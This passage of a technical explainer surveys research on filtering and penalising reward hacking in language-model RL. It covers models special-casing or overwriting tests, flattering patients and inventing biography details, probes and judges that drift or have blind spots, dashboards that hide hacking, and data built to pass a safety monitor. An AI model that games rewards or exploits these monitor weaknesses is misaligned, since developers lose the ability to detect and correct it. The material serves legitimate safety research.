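with both averages taken before any penalty. Without a filter, the last factors equal one. Screening multiplies the difference in reward by a number that is never negative, so it can weaken the push toward hacking but can't reverse it. A penalty changes the difference itself, so it can.

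| Share of responses that are hacks | No filter | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.95 | +0.20 | −0.45 |
| 10% | +1.95 | +0.21 | −0.45 |
| 50% | +1.95 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| 90% | +1.95 | +0.98 | −0.45 |

When hacks are rare, filtering removes about 90% of the push toward hacking. This protection weakens as hacks become more common, because missed hacks make up more of what the filter keeps. When 90% of responses are hacks, half of the kept responses are hacks. The filter also discards 82% of the batch, and if the update is averaged over only the kept responses, the push toward hacking is stronger than with no filter. Something like this happened in one of the December runs, where the few missed hacks had a large influence on the update once the filter was removing more than half of the responses.

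The penalty's advantage depends on the problem's difficulty. When the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, honest work pays better only if

solve rate > 1 − (share of hacks caught − share of honest attempts flagged)

With this detector, the threshold is 20%, which was also the base model's average solve rate. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, trying earns an average reward of 0.35 and cheating earns 0.8. With a penalty of this size, cheating would therefore still earn more on the hardest problems, and cheating did break out in one of the December runs with a 90% accurate detector and a penalty. A penalty above 3.75 would make cheating the worse choice even on problems that the policy never solves, but it would also punish false alarms more severely.

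### Ten seeds and three environments

The November 2026 study trained the same model for up to 400 steps with ten seeds per method. It included more realistic detectors of two kinds, probes and judges. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge is a second language model that reads the response. Neither had been given examples of this loophole.

With standard penalties, most runs still learned to hack. The threshold above predicts some of this hacking even if the policy never learns to evade the detector. On held-out responses, the probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers, so honest work would earn a higher reward than hacking only on problems with a solve rate above 59%. The judge caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest answers, which puts its threshold at 36%.

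Results also depended on whether the policy could learn to evade the detector. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar accuracy. Random errors follow no pattern that a policy could learn, while real detectors make systematic errors. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges for robustness as well as accuracy. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, though they had looked no better beforehand.

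The one clear benefit of screening with probes was that it prevented a drift in the model's internal activations that occurred under penalties. This drift lowered the probe's scores even for text that would have looked suspicious in the original model. Some screened runs still hacked, though, by writing responses that the probe had misjudged from the beginning. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

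Drift can occur without any hacking. In one run with a penalty and a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. By the end, the probe caught 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. Anyone looking only at the responses would have judged the run a success. For probes, Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties, and this run is a good reason to follow that advice if developers want to rely on the probe later.

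The study also compared interventions by their share of the reward early in training. Stronger interventions suppressed hacking more (a correlation of −0.65) and caused somewhat more drift (a correlation of 0.24 in absolute value). Under one of the strongest, a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs stopped attempting the task because useless answers that avoided the penalty received more reward than flagged attempts.

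Hacking broke out in four of ten screened runs, even though the detector was perfect and the filter removed every response that met the definition of a hack. Removing these responses meant that training neither directly encouraged nor directly discouraged hacking, which could still grow through related behavior in the responses that the filter kept. For example, the definition left out responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so these stayed in training at full reward. The December result of 0.9% is consistent with this, because if hacking breaks out in 40% of runs, three seeds will all avoid it about one time in five. Those earlier runs were also shorter.

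Screening did much better in the medical environment, where the model answers patients' questions. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the hack is to agree with a patient's incorrect suggestion, which earns 0.5. The improved design combined screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions. It reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level found in training without a loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points.

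The formula suggests why. A hack here gets less reward than a correct answer, so honest attempts get more reward on average once they succeed more than half the time. The base model got 25% of the standard questions right and 56% of the easy ones. On the easy set, a hack that the probe missed would often get less reward than the average honest attempt, and training would discourage hacking even without a penalty. The probe also flagged almost half of the honest answers, which leaves less data to learn from but hardly weakens the protection while hacks are rare.

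In the third environment, the model writes short biographies and can get more reward by inventing details. The average reward rose from 1.26 before training to 2.42 after a model learned to do this, so a hack that the probe missed was highly rewarded. The improved probe design reduced hacking by only 9 points, and a version without screening did slightly better. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

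### Filtering right answers by their reasoning

Some filters look for poor reasoning instead of deliberate cheating. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument and still get full reward. Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 26% of one mathematics model's correct answers.

A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can help find such answers. The simplest way to use one is to add its average score to the reward. Ye and colleagues use it as a filter instead:

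1. The policy writes more responses than the update needs.
2. The code separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
3. It keeps the right answers with the highest process scores.
4. It keeps a similar number of wrong answers, either at random or those with the lowest process scores.
5. GRPO trains on the kept responses, using only right or wrong as the reward.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

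| Model | GRPO | Process score added to reward | Filter, wrong answers at random | Filter, both kinds by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score to the reward made all three models perform worse than they did with plain GRPO. The policy learned to raise its process score without reasoning better, and its outputs became longer and less varied. Filtering with the same imperfect scores avoided these problems.

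The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain the difference. If every answer in a group is right, only their process scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into a full-sized update. With the filter, the answers in such a group have equal rewards, so the group contributes nothing to the update. In other groups, a higher process score helps a right answer only until the score is high enough for the answer to be kept. The policy gains little from raising the score further, so it has less incentive to exploit errors in the scores.

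The filter isn't very precise. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with 50% for a random half. That would reduce the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in slightly fewer of the filtered model's correct answers (6%) than of the GRPO model's (8%).

A control makes the accuracy gains more convincing. Keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers also changes the weights on prompts, as in PODS, but a random filter with the same balance did only slightly better than GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing better right answers. Using the scores to choose wrong answers is riskier, and did worse than GRPO on Llama, whose outputs differ from those the process model was trained on.

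### Predicting what an experience will teach

Another filter evaluates each experience by how learning from it would change the agent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this on small agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. These agents store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so the filter controls which experiences they store.

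For each new experience with a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one on the stored experiences and one on those plus the new experience. It then estimates how well each copy would do according to the agent's current learned estimate of reward, which it holds fixed during the comparison. It stores the new experience only if training on it doesn't lower the estimated score.

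In one grid world, the agent should push a box upward, but pressing a faulty cell at the bottom earns an extra 5 points. An agent that learns from this bonus starts moving the box down, which still scores badly under the current estimate, so the method rejects the experience. If the same bonus is at the top, collecting it doesn't interfere with the task, and the method accepts the experience.

If the estimate is always within ε of the true score, the method provably rejects any experience that would lower the true score by more than 2ε and keeps any that would raise it by more than 2ε. In all seven environments, agents with the filter did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

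Discarding a harmful experience worked better than storing it with a large negative reward, which supports filtering, but for a reason specific to the method. Stored punishments also affect the temporary copies, which then avoid the hack, so the comparison no longer shows where a new experience would lead. Language models trained with GRPO don't have this problem.

The method also needs to start with experience that contains no hacking, because the filter will let a hack through if the agent's reward estimate already gives it a high value. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward estimate worked just as well as the filter, so much of the benefit came from clean starting data. Clean data was also essential in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. Training two copies to judge one experience would take a great deal of compute for a large language model. For the simulated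 robots, the procedure made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though it skipped unsurprising experiences.

### Detectors with a blind spot

A detector's average miss rate can be misleading. Suppose 90% of early hacks take a form the detector always catches, and the other 10% take a form it never catches. The miss rate starts at 10%, as in the worked example. But the filter keeps every hack of the second form, so it doesn't slow that form's growth.

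Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this with a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In one of them, answers to certain questions earn a small bonus for containing particular filler words, and the detector recognizes all but one of these words. Across the six environments, penalties and screening both nearly eliminated the hacks that the detector could detect but left high rates of the others, so screening did not protect against hacks that the detector systematically missed.

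The same problem affected supervised training of a 32-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Half of the examples contained hacks, and the simulated detector caught 20% of these. Removing them reduced the share of hacks only to 44%, and the resulting model hacked more than almost every alternative. With a perfect filter, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, however, it hacked on roughly 30%, the same as before training. The perfect filter had only kept the model from learning to hack more. These results come from one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

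Ward and colleagues propose keeping flagged responses but controlling which parameters they update. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged ones update only the second, which the developers delete after training. Their method, GRAFT, is unrelated to the method of the same name by Anil and colleagues.

Flagged hacks keep their full reward during training, so training does little to push the policy toward hacks that the detector would miss. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the Countdown-Code task, a penalty eliminated the detectable hacks, but 26% of responses still contained other hacks. With GRAFT, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

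Models trained with this method often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, probably in part because some useful skills ended up in the parameters that the developers deleted. If the policy comes to write only hacks during training, it has no honest solutions left to learn from. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and detectors for which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often real detectors have such blind spots.

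## The view that filtering hides reward hacking

A filter selects responses by something visible, such as whether the final answer is a cheat. Training then reinforces everything in the responses that pass, including the reasoning and habits that led to the answer. On this view, a model can become more inclined to hack even when it trains only on responses that don't cheat. Filtering can also hide this tendency from developers, because if they count hacks after filtering, they miss the ones the filter removed.

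### Reasoning and answer

Split a response y into its reasoning z and its final answer a. The logarithm of its probability is then a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(a | z, x)

Training on an honest response raises both terms. Suppose the reasoning considers special-casing a test (writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected output), but the answer solves the problem properly. Raising the first term makes such reasoning more common, which favors hacking, but raising the second makes an honest answer more likely to follow it, which works against hacking.

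If the responses come from the policy itself, filtering also makes suspicious reasoning rarer. Let h(z) be the chance that reasoning z ends in a hack, and h the average chance. Among honest responses, z appears with probability

π(z | x) · (1 − h(z)) / (1 − h)

so reasoning that leads to hacks more often than average becomes less common. A policy that simply imitates its own honest responses should therefore hack less. For hacking to grow, something else has to spread the suspicious reasoning or habit, such as a different source of responses or a reward that favors it.

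### Honest answers written under a hacking prompt

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner built their training set from a different source of responses in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, published in August 2025.

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by special-casing it.
2. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. With this prompt, the model hacked in 28% of its responses, according to a second language model acting as judge.
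3. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept one honest response at random, if there was one.
4. They checked the kept responses by hand, which left 146 examples.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed. As a control, they also fine-tuned it with the system prompt left in.

They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind, both with and without the system prompt. The control model hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest answers. The model trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more than the baseline, although it was trained on the same responses.

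The researchers also trained on examples that were all hacks. When they kept the system prompt during training, the model hacked only slightly more than one trained on honest examples without the prompt. One reader fairly objected that this comparison is misleading, since a model that sees the prompt during training may learn to hack only when told to. Hacks trained without the prompt are the better comparison, and they produced more hacking than any other condition.

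One possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. This usually works only between models that share the same starting point, so the team tested it by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses. Training on these responses without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Still, in every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

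### How removing the prompt can raise hacking

A toy model with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Suppose that 40% of responses with reasoning focused on passing the tests end in a hack, and that no other responses do. Suppose also that the hacking prompt makes this kind of reasoning six times as common.

| Share of responses | Plain prompt | Hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Test-focused reasoning, hack | 4% | 24% |
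| Test-focused reasoning, honest answer | 6% | 36% |
| Other reasoning, honest answer | 90% | 40% |
| Test-focused share of the honest responses | 6% | 47% |

Under the hacking prompt, filtering lowers the share of test-focused reasoning from 60% to 47%. If the model trains with that prompt, it learns to reason this way less often, and hacking falls. But under the plain prompt, the model used such reasoning only 10% of the time, so training on the same responses with the plain prompt raises the share toward 47%. If the share reached 47% and the link between reasoning and hacking stayed the same, the hacking rate would rise from 4% to 19%.

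The honest answers in the training set weaken the link between test-focused reasoning and hacking, but to cancel the increase, they would have to reduce the chance that such reasoning ends in a hack from 40% to about 8%. For a model that starts out using test-focused reasoning 80% of the time under the plain prompt, the same data would reduce hacking from 32% to 19%. This matches the opposite results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

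The toy model also shows that the prompt change causes the harm. Training treats responses from one distribution as though they came from another, and importance weights correct this mismatch. If test-focused responses were weighted by 1/6 and the others by 2.25, the test-focused share of the kept responses would fall back to 6%.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy generates samples and trains on them under the same prompt, so this experiment is weak evidence about it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner thought the mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hacked. The experiment is more relevant to developers who generate examples with a carefully written prompt and then remove the prompt for training, so that the model learns to behave as if it were there. The model may also learn anything else the prompt encouraged.

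### The dispute over the kept reasoning

Readers of the post argued that the labels were perfect only for the final answers. After one reader asked to see random examples, the team had a language model analyze the reasoning traces kept after filtering. In its analysis, 50% of the traces mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identify a test as wrong. If these readers are right, the training set openly taught the model to think about passing tests, so the increase in hacking is much less surprising.

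The team replied that most of the reasoning was harmless. Of ten traces picked at random, they judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. In one of the suspicious traces, a test incorrectly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around incorrect tests, then wrote a function that returned the minimum. The team agreed that the direction of the effect was unsurprising, but its size surprised them because it outweighed the effect of training on answers that were honest every time.

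I think the critics make a stronger case against the title than against the result. The reasoning was plainly contaminated, but the dispute is about filtering on outcomes, and an outcome filter would have passed every one of these examples.

Another reader suggested that the filter had changed which problems were in the training set. If it removed the problems that naturally lead to hacking, the remaining ones would be those where the model talked about hacking but had little reason to do it. The reader predicted that keeping one honest response per problem would at least halve the part of the effect that carries over to other models, but the team had already done this. Even if the model hacked a problem 90% of the time, ten attempts would include an honest one 65% of the time, so the selection of problems probably explains little of the effect.

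A third objection was that the judge might have missed some hacks. It had missed two or three, which the researchers found by hand and removed. Also, they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and identifying the hack didn't require a judge.

Several readers asked the team to train a model on only the code, without the reasoning. The team agreed that this would be valuable, but neither the post nor the discussion reports a result. If the effect disappeared, developers could prevent it by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. If it remained, the model would be learning the tendency from the honest programs themselves, and a filter that looked for suspicious content would miss it. The team also planned to remove traces that mention tests. They predicted that halving the number of these traces would shrink the effect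 by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

Filtering samples by checking their reasoning favors responses in which the model intends to cheat but doesn't say so, much as penalizing visible cheating can teach a model to hide it.

Turner took the result as support for the broader idea that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. One reader pointed out that the experiment tests a narrower claim, that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. The gradient makes the same words more probable in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve strengthening the computation that originally produced them. The case for hidden hacking depends only on the narrower claim, which the policy gradient formula already implies.

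### Changing the prompt in the opposite direction

The same mechanism can reduce hacking if the training prompt is more permissive than the one used for generation. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues propose this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), where "specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking. The policy writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them as if they had answered a prompt that permits it. The reward function stays the same.

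In the toy model, responses written under the plain prompt contain test-focused reasoning 10% of the time and hacks 4% of the time. Under the hacking prompt, the model would produce test-focused reasoning 60% of the time and hacks 24% of the time. Training on the plain-prompt responses paired with the hacking prompt therefore teaches the model to hack less under that prompt, even if nobody removes the 4% that are hacks. Importance weights would cancel this benefit, just as they would cancel the harm in the earlier experiment.

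Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use a related method that starts from a fixed set of bad examples. They add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, then test the model without that instruction. The idea is that if the prompt already accounts for the hacks, imitating them should do little to make the model more inclined to hack in general.

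In their main test, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that were all hacks. The model wrote more correct solutions and hacked less when trained with inoculation prompts than without them. With two of the four prompts, it did better than it had before training, probably because the bad examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

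Instructions that more strongly provoked the unwanted behavior before training usually worked better as inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure it usefully. But small differences in wording could matter a lot. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

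Inoculation prompting also has drawbacks. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, using it during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20%, but the true success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the hacks before fine-tuning, or penalizing them during reinforcement learning, preserved performance better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can confine misbehavior to certain contexts without removing it. For example, a model trained with an inoculation prompt may behave well under the usual test prompt but badly under another.

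### Habits that a perfect filter keeps

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* provides the best evidence for hidden hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hacking emerged in four of ten runs with a perfect detector, and the prompts were the same during generation and training. The hacking may have come from the habit, mentioned earlier, of overwriting the tests while also solving the problem, which didn't count as a hack.

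Suppose 10% of responses overwrite the test function, and all of these pass. Suppose also that 35% of responses contain a correct solution, both among those that overwrite the tests and among those that don't. The detector removes the 65% of overwriting responses that contain no correct solution. Among the remaining responses, all of those that overwrite the tests pass, but only 35% of the others do. Training therefore reinforces overwriting, even though none of the remaining responses is a hack.

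Under the screening formula, the push toward overwriting the tests is 37% as strong as it would be without a filter. The habit can then spread to problems the policy can't solve, where overwriting the tests is a hack. With a penalty that cancels the reward for hacks, responses that overwrite the tests earn full reward 35% of the time, the same as other responses, so training doesn't favor the habit. This fits the December 2025 benchmark, in which a penalty with a perfect detector kept hacking at about 0%.

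The numbers are illustrative, and other habits may explain what happened in the real runs. Wong and colleagues also kept applying the KL penalty to dropped responses. That would slightly discourage hacks that had become more common than in the original model, but evidently not enough to stop them.

### Counting hacks after the filter

If a filter catches every hack and the training dashboard counts hacks only among the kept responses, the dashboard will show zero however often the policy hacks. The table shows a policy whose hacking rate rises from 5% to 40%, with 1,000 responses at each point.

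| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 50 | 400 |
| Honest and correct | 380 | 380 |
| Honest and wrong | 570 | 220 |
| **Hacking rate among kept responses** | **0%** | **0%** |
| Success rate among kept responses | 40% | 63% |
| Hacking rate before the filter | 5% | 40% |
| Rejection rate | 5% | 40% |
| Honest solutions as a share of all responses | 38% | 38% |

Here each additional hack replaces an attempt that would have failed, as might happen if the policy hacks the problems it can't solve. The dashboard shows no hacking and a 23-point rise in the success rate, although the policy solves no more problems than before. Rising truncation can mislead developers in the same way if truncated samples are masked.

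The most direct remedy is to log the hacking rate before the filter removes anything. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones during training. By that measure, the late policy in the table is hacking and the early one isn't. If they had counted only the responses that passed their perfect screen, they would have found no hacking in any of the ten runs.

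Developers should also plot the rejection rate over time. With a perfect filter it equals the raw hacking rate. With an imperfect one, let c be the share of hacks it catches and f the share of honest responses it flags by mistake. Then

hacking rate = (rejection rate − f) / (c − f)

If c is 90% and f is 10%, the rejection rate in the example rises from 14% to 42%, and the formula recovers the true rates of 5% and 40%. Recording each reason for rejection separately helps, because the total rejection rate would stay at 40% if truncation fell from 35% to zero while hacking rose from 5% to 40%.

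The formula fails if the detector gets worse during training. If c had fallen to 45% by the end, the filter would reject only 24% of responses, and the developer would estimate a hacking rate of 17.5%. In three runs where Wong and colleagues penalized responses flagged by a language model judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so measuring with a different judge may not help much.

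An exact check or human review of a random sample is safer. The sample needs to include kept responses, because missed hacks end up among them. If reviewers find no hacks among 300 randomly chosen kept responses, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

Finally, developers can test the policy with the filter off by giving it new problems with the loophole open and counting every response. Wong and colleagues also test with the loophole closed, which measures how well the model can do the task but not how often it would cheat. Testing under several prompts also matters, because the model that Ward and colleagues trained on perfectly filtered programming examples rarely hacked by default but still did so when asked.

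Even an unfiltered score can mislead if it combines several things. In the biography environment, the main performance score rose from 0.96 to 1.46 as the model learned to invent details, while the share of its claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

### Data that passes a safety screen

These measurements depend on being able to recognize a bad response by looking at it. But some data can teach bad behavior even though no single example looks bad enough to reject. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. The monitor resembled those that Anthropic uses in production, where such monitors are one of several defenses.

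This was a deliberate attempt to defeat the monitor, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training data has the same effect. But it does mean developers can't infer a model's behavior from its data passing a screen, so they have to test the trained model as well.

### When filtering prevents hacking and when it hides it

Filtering is most likely to prevent hacking under these conditions:

- **The policy hasn't learned the hack yet, and the filter removes every example of it.** Khalifa and colleagues kept hacking near zero through later reinforcement learning by cleaning the examples first.
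- **Honest attempts earn more on average than the hacks that the detector misses.** This was often true on the easier medical questions, where an intervention that included screening worked well. Easier problems help even without a detector. In the coding environment, they reduced the share of runs that hacked from 100% to 60%.
- **The policy imitates honest responses under the prompt that produced them.** In the perfect-labels experiment, the model hacked less when the system prompt stayed in place.

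Filtering is more likely to hide hacking under these:

- **The kept responses come from a source that encouraged hacking.** The same 146 honest examples increased hacking once the researchers removed the system prompt.
- **The definition of a hack leaves out a related habit that still earns full reward.** This may be why hacking broke out in some runs with a perfect detector.
- **The detector always misses one kind of hack.** In the toy environments that Ward and colleagues built, a developer who relied on such a detector to measure hacking would have seen almost none of it.
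- **Developers look only at what passes the filter.** A dashboard limited to kept responses would hide a rise in hacking just as it would have hidden the rise in truncation in *EasyPPO*.
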